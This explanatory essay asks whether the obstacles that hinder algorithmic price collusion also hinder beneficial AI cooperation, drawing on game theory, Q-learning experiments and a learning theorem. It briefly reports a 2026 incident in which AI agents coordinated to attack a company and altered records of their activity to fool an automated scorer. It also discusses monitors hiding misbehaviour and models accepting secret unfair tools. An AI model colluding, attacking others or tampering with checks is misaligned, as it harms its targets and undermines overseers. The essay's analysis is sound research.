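# Do the obstacles that prevent harmful AI coordination also prevent beneficial cooperation?

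## What do collusion and cooperation have in common, and where does the question come from?

An AI agent is a program that observes its situation and acts toward a goal without waiting for a person to approve each step. Companies increasingly run such agents alongside one another. For example, pricing programs compete with other pricing programs, and teams of agents divide up large software projects. An agent's earnings or success at its task then depend on what the others do. This gives agents a reason to coordinate, meaning to act in ways that benefit them only if the others do their share. People want some of this coordination, but not all of it. Researchers who work on the wanted kind call their field cooperative AI, while those who worry about the unwanted kind, many of them economists and competition lawyers, write about algorithmic collusion.

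Two sellers of the same product both earn well if they keep the price high. Either could earn more by undercutting the other, but if both undercut, both earn little. Two fishing fleets on one lake face the same incentives. If both limit their catch, the stock renews itself and both earn well. Either could earn more by taking extra fish while the other holds back, but if neither holds back, the lake empties and both earn little. The two cases differ in their effect on other people: the sellers' customers hope the arrangement will fail, while the villages around the lake hope it will last. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, classifies the shared lake under conflict, because the harm comes from agents failing to hold back, and price-setting under collusion, because the harm comes from their restraint.

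The comparison is imperfect because a smaller catch also makes fish more expensive this season, so a fish buyer might see the fleets exactly as a shopper sees the sellers. To tell collusion from cooperation, we have to look beyond the players' own payoffs to the effects on outsiders, meaning anyone outside a group of agents who is affected by what it does, such as a customer, the public or an overseer.

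### Defining collusion

Hammond and colleagues call any unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a page on research the charity would like to fund, also defines it as "undesired cooperation". Hammond and colleagues note that the word generally has a narrower meaning, secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, and that the classic examples also break a law, a rule or an ethical standard. Most of the recent definitions for AI combine some of these elements. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the usual meaning of collusion as a coordinated departure from rules or norms to gain an advantage at the expense of others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires secret collaboration against the rules or aims of the system's designer.

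There are decent reasons to drop the extra conditions when the colluders are programs. It is hard to ascribe an intention to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover what it does. Lawyers also distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they do not. Hammond and colleagues expect this distinction to become less clear for agents whose communication looks nothing like ours. They add a case that the classic definitions miss, in which agents share a goal from the start and so have no temptation to defect, but the goal is one that people do not want.

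Economists define collusion differently, by its mechanism. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) defines it as the strategies that produce high prices, not the high prices themselves. Under these strategies, each firm rewards its rival for keeping the price up and punishes it for cutting. Courts have rarely tried to find such strategies directly, because the strategies are in managers' heads, so courts look for evidence that the managers talked. A pricing program's strategy, however, is in its code, which an inspector can read or test by feeding in data and observing the prices it sets.

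Harrington's definition is the most precise one available, but it still depends on a judgment about who ought to win. Two fishing fleets can run the same scheme as his firms, with each fleet responding to a year of overfishing by the other by overfishing the next year. The firms count as colluders and the fleets as conservationists because his definition ties the scheme to prices above the competitive level, which everybody already knows are bad for the public.

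The mechanism may also leave out cases that customers would care about. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues published *Algorithmic Collusion without Threats* in 2025. A reply, *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026), argues that the paper is not about collusion, but concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that prices naively from one that manipulates the market. It concludes that regulation has to reach both, which is sensible and makes the label "collusion" rather less important.

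### The 2026 dispute

In 2026, AI safety researchers argued about whether anyone can define collusion without saying whom it harms. The argument followed the July incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated on a message board and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises the incident.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) had already offered a general, formal definition of collusion for learning agents. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), the definition is that agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. The sceptics objected that anybody can be a victim. Suppose an AI agent tries to break into a data centre, a monitoring program alerts a human auditor, and the auditor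 shuts the agent down. The monitor and the auditor have acted jointly and benefited at the agent's expense, so under the definition they colluded. The sceptics saw only one way to avoid this unwanted result, which was to admit that collusion means cooperation that people do not like.

Others answered that the dictionary definition of collusion, a secret agreement, already settles this. Agents that divide up a coding job would willingly tell an outsider what they are doing, so they are cooperating. A monitor colludes if it agrees to keep quiet about an agent's misbehaviour, but not if it openly reports it. On this view, the asymmetry is real and doesn't depend on whose side one takes.

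The reply was that commentators called the incident collusion even though an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to evade detection by people. Some disputed this finding because agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, but the investigators concluded that the agents did this to fool an automated scorer. Secrecy is also not enough to make cooperation collusion. Friends who secretly plan a surprise party have not colluded, unless perhaps the guest of honour would not want one.

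The reply seems right about the word "collusion", but those who define it by secrecy still have a practical point, which their opponents partly granted. As long as people can stop AI agents whenever they notice something wrong, the most dangerous unwanted coordination will have to be hidden. Secrecy is therefore worth searching for, but it is a poor definition of collusion. Harm alone is a poor definition too, because two friends who improve one friend's business plan may ruin her competitors, and society treats that as fair. The *Interpretability* paper's definition similarly leaves it to an external party to say which joint actions are acceptable and which are harmful.

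So the definitions have to mention outsiders. Coordination, the neutral term, is collusion when it harms outsiders or they do not want it, and beneficial cooperation when they want it or would accept it.

### Two games

Game theory reduces such situations to what each player gets. The sellers and the fleets each face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

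| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A seller cooperates by keeping its price high, and a fishing fleet cooperates by limiting its catch. In the standard notation, a player receives T = 5 (the temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 (the reward) when both cooperate, P = 1 (the punishment) when both defect, and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

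If the game is played only once, then, customers get low prices and the fleets empty the lake. But real sellers and fleets meet repeatedly. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that can depend on everything that has happened so far, rather than a single choice. Cooperation requires players to use this history. Harrington points out that if they ignore it, low prices in every round remain the only equilibrium.

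The simplest rule with memory is the grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. Whether the threat works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A player who goes on cooperating with a grim-trigger opponent gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

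R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, and at that value both streams are worth 6. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. The threat is also credible, because defecting is the best response once the opponent has switched to permanent defection. In *Hybrid Collusion*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) apply the same formula to a laboratory market with three sellers, where undercutting earns 1,440, joint high prices earn 800 and joint low prices earn 480. In that market, δ has to reach two-thirds.

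Punishment doesn't have to last forever, either. Harrington works through a rule under which players punish for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. For very patient players, the number of rounds has to exceed (T − R)/(R − P). This equals 1 in the table above, so two rounds of low prices are enough to make a price cut unprofitable.

The folk theorem generalises all this. In an endlessly repeated game with patient enough players, any achievable outcome that gives each player more than it could secure on its own can be sustained as a Nash equilibrium. These outcomes include constant cooperation, but also many patterns in which one player does rather better than the other. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium players will reach, and it doesn't account for effects on outsiders.

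The stag hunt is a game that models this remaining problem. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who goes for the stag, because a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. But if the other hunter goes for a hare, the best response is to do the same. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Hunting the stag together is better for everybody, but hunting hares is safer. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability *p*, choosing the stag yields 4 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so a hunter should choose it only when *p* is above three-quarters.

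Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can give it the structure of a stag hunt. Suppose two players with δ = 0.9 choose between only two rules, grim trigger and permanent defection. Against a grim-trigger opponent, grim trigger earns 30 and permanent defection earns 14. Against a permanent defector, they earn 9 and 10 respectively. Each rule is therefore the best response to itself, as in the stag hunt. Repetition removes the temptation to cheat a grim-trigger opponent, but each player still has to predict which rule the other will follow.

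### Learning by trial and error

None of this explains how a program that knows nothing about game theory would arrive at a strategy like the grim trigger. Much of the research on pricing programs studies Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Harrington thinks Q-learning is closer than simpler learning models to how pricing agents are likely to adapt in real markets.

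The estimates sit in a table. If a seller can charge a high or a low price and remembers only the last round, there are four situations (both high, both low, and two mixed ones) and two actions, so the table has eight entries. After each round the program changes one of them, the entry for the action *a* that it has just taken in situation *s*:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

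Here *r* is the profit just earned, *s′* is the situation that follows, and the maximum is the highest entry for that new situation. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9, the entry for "high price after both priced high" is 20, and both sellers price high again. The seller earns 3, the best entry in the next situation is the same 20, and the new value is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 20) = 20.1. If both sellers keep pricing high, the entry rises slowly toward 30, the value of permanent cooperation worked out above. The program never needs a model of its customers or its rival.

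A program that always took the action with the highest entry might never find out that another was better. So it also explores, sometimes trying other actions to learn about them. In the most common scheme, it picks an action at random with some small probability and otherwise takes the one with the highest entry. Mathematicians have proved that, under some technical conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment. In their survey *Algorithmic Pricing*, the economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019) explain that no such general guarantee exists for several learners at once, because each one's exploration disturbs the environment from which the others are learning.

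### Where the question comes from

That missing guarantee was once good news for buyers. In the mid-2010s, several legal scholars warned that pricing algorithms would spread tacit collusion well beyond markets with few sellers, where economists expect it. In 2017, Ittoo and Petit replied in *Algorithmic Pricing Agents and Tacit Collusion* that these scholars had overestimated the technology. They ran no experiment, but reviewed the main varieties of Q-learning and listed five challenges the algorithms would have to overcome to collude.

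The first challenge is designing the agent's preferences, since a program that takes joint rewards into account needs information about its competitors that is normally private. The second is data. Prices may be visible online, but costs are not, and in trade between businesses even prices are often hidden. The third is that the rival programs are learning too, so each agent is trying to "shoot a moving target". The fourth is scale. An agent that tracks every agent's values needs a table with n × m × Aⁿ entries for n agents, m situations and A actions. With two sellers, four situations and two prices, that is 32 entries, but with five sellers, a hundred situations and ten prices, it is 50 million. The fifth is balancing exploration against the use of what an agent already knows, which is harder when one agent's experiments disrupt another's learning.

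Ittoo and Petit discuss multiple equilibria within their third challenge, as an objection to the obvious fix of programming every agent to seek a Nash equilibrium. The sellers would first have to agree on that specification, which would be unlawful, and by the folk theorem there would still be many equilibria to choose from. Ittoo and Petit expected that Q-learning with neural networks might lower some of these barriers, and they called the matter an open research question.

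Economists made related arguments soon afterwards. According to Normann and Sternberg, Kühn and Tadelis claimed in 2018 that algorithms would struggle to coordinate without communicating, and that collusion among many firms was unlikely. In *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, Schwalbe (2018) similarly judged algorithmic collusion "not a particularly relevant competitive concern at present". He reasoned that research with human subjects had shown that exchanging information is vital to collusion once more than two firms compete, and that algorithms had learned to communicate only in limited ways. He also objected that the Q-learning sellers in the best-known experiment, by the economists who wrote the 2019 survey, learned slowly and never reached the full joint profit.

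Part of the sceptics' case applied only to older software. A program that follows fixed instructions can collude only if somebody writes in both the price to aim for and the punishment for undercutting it. Calvano and colleagues accept that the programmers then face the same coordination problem as human managers, and will probably have to talk to each other to solve it. A program that learns from experience needs no such instructions, so the sceptics' case for these programs depends entirely on how hard it is to learn to coordinate.

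The evidence for that difficulty came largely from people who were trying to overcome it. In the abstract, Schwalbe appeals to "computer scientists examining cooperation between algorithms". Dorner's critical review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), is more explicit. It takes a list of obstacles from a research programme on cooperative AI that involved researchers at the AI company DeepMind. The obstacles are that algorithms struggle to understand one another, communicate and commit themselves, and that they lack the norms and institutions that people rely on. Dorner reasons that collusion is a form of antisocial cooperation, so some or all of these problems should apply to it as much as to any other form. Ittoo and Petit fit the description more loosely, because they drew on general work about how several learners can reach a stable result. The researchers behind that work mostly wanted the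 learning to succeed and had no particular interest in cartels.

The inference is reasonable, but if an obstacle hinders the sellers and the fleets equally, every advance that helps the fleets save their lake will also help the sellers keep their prices up. The reassurance then lasts only until the cooperation researchers succeed. Dorner anticipated this and advised watching their progress as an early warning. If an obstacle hinders one kind of coordination more than the other, there may be room to encourage the wanted kind without the unwanted kind. Each obstacle has to be checked separately, and three matter most.

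Nonstationarity means that the best action keeps changing because the other agents are changing too. A fleet may learn that overfishing is profitable while its neighbour is still limiting its catch. By the time the fleet's estimates reflect this, the neighbour has changed its behaviour as it learned, so the estimates are out of date.

Equilibrium selection is the problem of which of several stable outcomes a group of agents ends up in, and it can arise even when all of them have good intentions. Dorner gives the example of two firms that both play grim trigger but disagree about which prices count as collusive. Each may mistake the other's normal behaviour for a defection, and they can end up selling at cost. Fishing fleets that disagree about what quota is fair can empty a lake in the same way.

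Exploration becomes an obstacle because sellers rarely find good joint behaviour by accident. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a seller that tries a high price while its rival stays low earns 0 instead of 1 and learns that high prices are a mistake. It earns 3 only if both try the high price at once. Calvano and colleagues used two programs that each explored 4% of the time by picking one of two prices at random, so each chose the worse-looking price in 2% of rounds. Starting from low prices, both would charge the high price together in about four of every 10,000 rounds. Exploration remains a problem after the programs have learned to keep prices high, because a random low price looks like undercutting to the rival and sometimes sets off a price war.

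## Can a learning algorithm tell harmful coordination from beneficial coordination?

The rule by which a Q-learning program updates its estimates takes no account of what happens to outsiders. This suggests an argument that every obstacle to coordination is symmetric, meaning that it hinders collusion and beneficial cooperation equally:

1. Each agent learns only from its own actions, observations and rewards.
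2. A harmful situation and a beneficial one can give the agents the same actions, observations and rewards, and differ only in what happens to outsiders.
3. Agents therefore behave the same way in two such situations, so whatever stops them from coordinating in one also stops them in the other.

### Adding outsiders to the prisoner's dilemma

The sellers and the fishing fleets face the same prisoner's dilemma. The table below adds illustrative payoffs for the outsiders they affect. Each seller that keeps its price high lowers the customers' payoff by 3, and each fleet that limits its catch raises the payoff of the villages around the lake by 3.

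| Outcome | Players' payoffs | Customers, if the players are sellers | Villages, if the players are fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | −6 | +6 |
| Only one cooperates | 0 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | −3 | +3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two sellers use Q-learning to set prices and two fishing fleets use it to set their catches. Both pairs face the same payoffs, start with the same estimates, and use the same random numbers for exploration. The sellers and the fleets then make equivalent choices in the first round, earn the same rewards, and update their estimates in the same way, so their choices also match in every later round. If the random numbers differ, their choices may differ too, but any given sequence of choices is equally likely for both pairs. So if the fleets have a 90% chance of failing to learn to limit their catch, the sellers have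 a 90% chance of failing to learn not to undercut each other.

The argument assumes what game theorists call uncoupled learning. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) describes learning rules as uncoupled if they cannot depend on the other players' payoffs or on how the others learn. Players who follow such rules can't set out to help or hurt one another, because they don't know what the others want. The rules are even less able to take customers and villagers into account, since they aren't players.

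Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that certain Q-learning programs learn to cooperate with copies of themselves. They call the resulting strategy both "cooperative" and "collusive", and their proof does not depend on whether the cooperation is harmful or beneficial.

### Where the premises can fail

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who expects an asymmetry has to find a premise that is false in practice. There are three obvious candidates.

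Outsiders may respond to what the agents do. Customers who dislike a price can stop buying, and villagers can report a fleet that overfishes. In a scenario from *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025), two AI companies choose whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. If both do, watchdogs notice and both companies lose new users. Such reactions change the agents' rewards, so a learner that knows nothing about privacy can still learn to avoid the loss. They help a learner distinguish harmful from beneficial coordination only if outsiders respond differently to the two, which they usually have good reason to do.

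Designers can also include the outsiders' interests in the reward. Suppose each agent's reward is its own payoff plus the outsiders' payoff from the table. If the other fleet limits its catch, a fleet gets 9 for limiting its own and 8 for overfishing. If the other fleet overfishes, it gets 3 for limiting its catch and 1 for overfishing. Limiting the catch is therefore always better for the fleet. A seller gets −3 for a high price whatever its rival does, and 2 or 1 for a low price. The same change to the reward removes both the fleets' incentive to overfish and the sellers' incentive to collude. However, a seller's owner chooses the seller's reward, and the owner profits from the high price.

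The addition to an agent's payoff must also depend on the agent's own actions. So and Ma show that the learning rules they study are unaffected by any part of a player's payoff that varies only with the other players' actions. If a fishing fleet used one of these rules, paying it for the fish its neighbour leaves in the lake would not change how it learns to behave.

Finally, an agent may recognise whether cooperating would harm others. People do, but this does not always lead them to act in the public's interest. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, had 120 Norwegian students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. For half of them, each defection also sent money to a student organisation that serves the whole campus, so cooperation came at the public's expense. In the first round, 35% of these students cooperated,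 compared with 55% of the others. Over the whole experiment, however, they cooperated more than the others (48% against 37%), although this difference was only weakly significant. Johnsen and Kvaløy suggest that players are surprised when a partner cooperates despite the harm, and that this strengthens the bond between them. By contrast, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, found that harm to outsiders made people less willing to match each other's cooperation, apparently out of guilt.

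A simple learner, such as a Q-learning program, has no reason to learn different behaviour for harmful and beneficial coordination if the rewards are the same. Given an extra input that reads "cartel" or "conservation", it will keep separate estimates for each label, but the rewards will not change. Recognition matters only if something else, such as earlier training, has already given the agent a reason to treat the cases differently. Language models have had such training. Backmann and colleagues tested nine of them in two kinds of game, first in neutral terms and then in stories where cooperating was the ethical choice. All nine cooperated more in the stories, but the increase varied widely, from 20% to 68% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 8% for one Qwen model. The stories never made cooperation the harmful choice, so the experiment does not show whether the models would cooperate less in that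 case. Recognition also depends on how the situation is described. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found that models that refused an advantage described as unfair often accepted it under neutral wording.

### Learners that stop using losing actions

So the symmetry argument is hard to refute for simple learners with fixed rewards. But we can't tell from it whether such learners will coordinate in both cases or in neither. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) answer this question for a large class of learners.

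In the best-known experiment on pricing programs, by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning sellers usually ended up with prices well above the competitive level. Nisan and Zerah ran two other standard learning methods in the same simulated market for a million rounds, and both settled on the competitive price. The researchers wanted to know which property of these two methods led to this result.

In this market the cheaper seller gets more of the customers, but not all of them. In the simplest version, production costs nothing and every customer buys from one of the two sellers, so a seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *q* earns *p*/(1 + e^(*p* − *q*)) per round. If their prices are equal, each gets half the customers. The competitive price is 2, at which each seller earns 1 per round and neither gains by changing its price alone. The sellers' joint profit has no upper limit, because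 customers buy however high the prices are. If customers can leave without buying, joint profit peaks at a finite price.

Low external regret was the obvious candidate for the property. A learner's external regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned across all rounds, given the rival's actions, and what the learner actually earned. Many standard methods guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks to zero or below over time. Nisan and Zerah prove that this guarantee is not enough, because some learners that satisfy it can sustain arbitrarily high prices.

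The construction relies on the sellers varying their prices together. Suppose both charge 3 in ten rounds out of eleven, and 30 in the eleventh. Each earns about 2.73 per round, nearly three times the competitive profit. Neither seller could earn more by switching to a fixed price. The best fixed price, about 26.75, wins most of the customers in the rare expensive rounds but almost none in the others, and earns only 2.34 per round. So neither seller has any external regret, even though customers pay far too much.

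Undercutting would still be profitable. In the ordinary rounds, a price of about 2.56 would earn 1.56 instead of 1.50. To detect this, a learner has to make a more specific comparison, between what it earned in the rounds in which it charged 3 and what it would have earned by charging 2.56 in just those rounds. Internal regret measures this missed gain, and Nisan and Zerah show that learners that eliminate it do not collude in this market.

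They settle on a weaker property that covers more learners. They call an action empirically dominated, or δ-dominated, if some alternative would have earned strictly more in all but a small fraction δ of the rounds so far. Here δ is a tolerance, not the discount factor. With δ = 0.01, an action is dominated after 1,000 rounds if it has matched or beaten the alternative in at most ten of them.

A domination-avoiding learner eventually almost never uses such actions. Formally, for any error rate ε > 0, there must be some tolerance δ such that in the long run the learner uses δ-dominated actions in at most a share ε of rounds, whatever the other players do. This requirement is modest, since the learner can keep using an action that loses in 60% of rounds, or one with a poor average, as long as the action doesn't lose nearly every time.

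Many familiar methods meet the condition, including fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to how often the others have used each action, and mean-based learning, in which a player avoids actions whose average reward has been clearly lower than another action's. A learner with memory is also domination-avoiding if it runs a separate copy of a domination-avoiding method for each of finitely many situations, such as each pair of prices in the last round.

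Nisan and Zerah's main theorem is that when all the players in a finite game learn in this way, the share of rounds in which they use iteratively dominated actions approaches zero. An action is dominated if another action does better against everything the opponents might do. Removing the dominated actions leaves a smaller game in which more actions may be dominated, and the theorem covers every action removed by repeating this step until no dominated actions remain.

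The proof follows the same steps. Suppose a player keeps using an action even though another action beats it against everything the opponents still do. The inferior action can match the better one only in rounds when an opponent uses an action that has nearly disappeared. Those rounds make up a vanishing share of the total, so the inferior action becomes empirically dominated, and a domination-avoiding learner drops it. Another player's action can then become dominated in the same way.

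In the simple market above, suppose sellers can charge anything from 1 to 5 in steps of a half. A price of 5 always earns less than 4.5, so both sellers drop it. Then 4.5 always earns less than 4, and so on down. A price of 3 makes sense at the start, because against a rival that charges 5 it earns 2.64, while 2.5 earns only 2.31. But once nobody charges more than 3, a price of 2.5 is always better. The sellers drop the lowest prices in the same way, starting from 1, until only 2 and 2.5 are left. Nisan and Zerah prove that, in general, only prices within two steps of the competitive price survive.

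Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, had reached similar results for mean-based learners in other pricing games. Nisan and Zerah extend them to this more difficult market and to a wider class of learners, but their guarantee concerns the long run. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) notes that proofs in this area usually describe what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and that the speed depends on the learner. Customers could therefore overpay for quite some time before the guarantee applies.

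### What the theorem implies for the two games

Nisan and Zerah do not apply their theorem to the sellers and fleets or to the stag hunt, so the analysis below is derived from their definitions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more than cooperating whatever the other player does. Cooperating is therefore empirically dominated from the first round, and a domination-avoiding learner will almost entirely stop doing it, whatever kind of opponent it faces. The learner doesn't take outsiders' payoffs into account, so it stops cooperating both when sellers would collude against their customers and when fishers would limit their catch to preserve a shared lake.

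In the stag hunt, by contrast, the better action depends on what the other hunter does, so the theorem rules out neither action. If both hunters have hunted the stag so far, hunting hares has been the worse choice in every round, and domination-avoiding learners will keep hunting the stag together. If they started with hares, they will keep hunting hares for the same reason. Coordination on the stag is therefore possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

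This is where the symmetry argument needs a qualification. It compares situations with the same structure, and harmful and beneficial coordination need not have the same structure. In a dilemma, each player gains by letting the others down. In a common-interest game, one outcome is best for every player, so the difficulty is reaching it together. The stag hunt is a common-interest game, and the sellers' and fleets' game is a dilemma. Structure and effect on outsiders can combine in any way:

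| | Outsiders lose | Outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma** | Sellers keep prices high | Fleets limit their catch |
| **Common-interest game** | Agents pursue a shared goal that people do not want | Agents divide up a software project |

The argument for symmetry applies only within each row, so it gives no reason to expect a cartel to be as hard to sustain as a well-organised software team. An ordinary cartel belongs in the top row because each member can gain by cutting its price. Much of the cooperation that people want from AI agents probably belongs in the bottom row, particularly if a single developer rewards the whole team for the result. Domination-avoiding learners would then be poor at fixing prices but could still be good teammates.

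How much wanted cooperation belongs in the bottom row is an empirical question. Nisan and Zerah mention autonomous navigation, network routing and resource sharing as settings where cooperation would be welcome. Two cars that must avoid each other have a common interest, but drivers who all choose the fastest road can make everyone late, and a shared resource is the standard example of a dilemma. The bottom row also includes agents that already share an unwanted goal, and the theorem offers no protection against them.

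The absence of a dilemma does not guarantee cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) describes a test in which language model agents needed information from one another and could send it without losing anything themselves. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible performance, while others stayed below 20%. The agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, but sending information did not affect the sender's own payoff. A learner that maximises only its own payoff therefore does equally well whether it helps or not. Empirical domination requires a strict loss, so the theorem would allow either behaviour. A designer who wants common-interest behaviour has to make sure that the agents' payoffs give them a common interest.

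### Learners outside the theorem

Nisan and Zerah identify foresight as the main limit of their result. A domination-avoiding learner evaluates each action by its immediate payoff, so it cannot keep accepting less now to earn more later. Q-learning programs can, because they add the value of the next situation to the immediate reward. Once such a program has learned that undercutting a grim-trigger rival earns less in the long run, it will keep choosing the high price, even though undercutting would have earned more in each individual round. The theorem still covers a learner that remembers past prices but ignores the future effects of its actions.

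Bertrand and colleagues prove that foresighted learners can reach cooperation. Their programs start by always defecting and end with a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. A defection then leads to one round of mutual punishment, after which cooperation resumes. The proof requires that the programs start with sufficiently optimistic estimates of the value of cooperation and that the discount factor exceed (T − R)/(R − P). For the sellers and fleets this ratio is 1, which no discount factor can exceed, so a single round of punishment is too mild to deter defection. If the temptation payoff T were 4 instead of 5, any discount factor above 0.5 would be high enough.

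An agent could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by choosing between whole strategies instead of single prices. For patient players, the choice between grim trigger and permanent defection is a stag hunt, so neither strategy is dominated. This is again a derivation, but it matters in practice because the theorem does not cover sellers that compare pricing policies over a whole year instead of prices round by round.

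Even a learner without foresight can fall outside the theorem if it never gets information about what its other options would have earned. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma without information that a rival exists. Each program tracks only the average reward from each of its own actions. Two identical programs that choose without randomness always make the same move, so each observes that a high price earns 3 and a low price earns 1, but never observes that undercutting would earn 5. Such pairs always settle on the high price. If both instead keep choosing at random with some fixed probability, they never settle on it in the long run. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites earlier research showing that programs that learn only from the prices they charge can keep prices near the monopoly level, while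 those that also work out what other prices would have earned end up competing.

Two fleets can avoid overfishing their lake in the same ways that sellers can coordinate, either by looking ahead or by happening to move in step.

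## Does it matter that the other agents keep changing?

Looking ahead helps a program only if it can learn the consequences of its actions, which is harder when the other player is learning too. Ittoo and Petit counted this moving target among the obstacles to collusion.

### Why Q-learning loses its guarantee

The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes a stationary environment. Whenever the program takes a given action in a given situation, the reward and the next situation must come from the same probability distribution. Each experience is then another sample from that distribution, and with enough samples the program's estimates settle on the true values.

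A learning rival breaks this assumption, because a seller's profit depends on the rival's price. Suppose a seller in the prisoner's dilemma cares only about the current round and has a learning rate of 0.1. While its rival charges the high price, the low price earns 5, and the seller's estimate for the low price settles at 5. Then the rival learns to charge the low price too, and the low price earns only 1. After *n* more tries the estimate is 1 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ, so it takes 14 tries to fall below 2. By then the rival, which is learning from the seller too, may have changed again.

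Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain that when several Q-learning programs learn together, there is no guarantee that they will settle into stable behaviour or that each will end up with the best response to the others. Both may still happen, and a researcher can check by running the programs. The sceptics had shown that nobody could prove the programs would learn to collude, but this left open whether they would.

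### Two Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning sellers in the simulated market that Nisan and Zerah later borrowed, in which customers can also leave without buying. The sellers choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. Each seller's memory holds only the previous round's two prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries in each seller's table. The discount factor is 0.95. The sellers price at random at first, and the probability of a random price then falls toward zero.

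The economists tried 100 learning rates and 100 speeds of fading, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. They counted a session as finished when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions got there, but slowly. The average was about 850,000 rounds at the midpoint of the grid, and several million where the sellers explored most. Nonstationarity explains much of the delay, because a seller's estimates cannot settle while its rival is still experimenting. (Critics argue that the high prices themselves depend on the way exploration fades, which is a separate question.)

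To compare markets, the economists measure the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 if the sellers earn what they would in a single round of competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) gives the benchmarks for this market. Each seller earns 0.223 per round at the competitive price of 1.473 and 0.337 at the monopoly price of 1.925. A seller that averages 0.32 therefore has a profit gain of (0.32 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.85.

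The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the whole grid. Calvano and colleagues examined one combination with a gain of 85% in detail. In about half of its sessions, each seller had learned an exact best response to the other, and on average the sellers lost only 0.2% of their profit by not playing a best response. So the second guarantee very nearly held in practice, even though it no longer held in theory.

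High prices could still be a mistake that both sellers happen to share. To test this, the economists forced one seller to undercut for a single round and then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in reply, and both returned to their old prices over the next five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, however large the original cut. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically cost the seller 3% to 4% of its discounted profit. Harrington defines collusion by this kind of reward and punishment.

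None of the sellers learned the grim trigger strategy, which punishes any price cut forever. Calvano and colleagues think this is because an exploring seller eventually undercuts by accident, and two grim-trigger players would then be stuck at low prices. The strategies that survived could recover from a disturbance. In this respect, nonstationarity may have made the collusion more robust.

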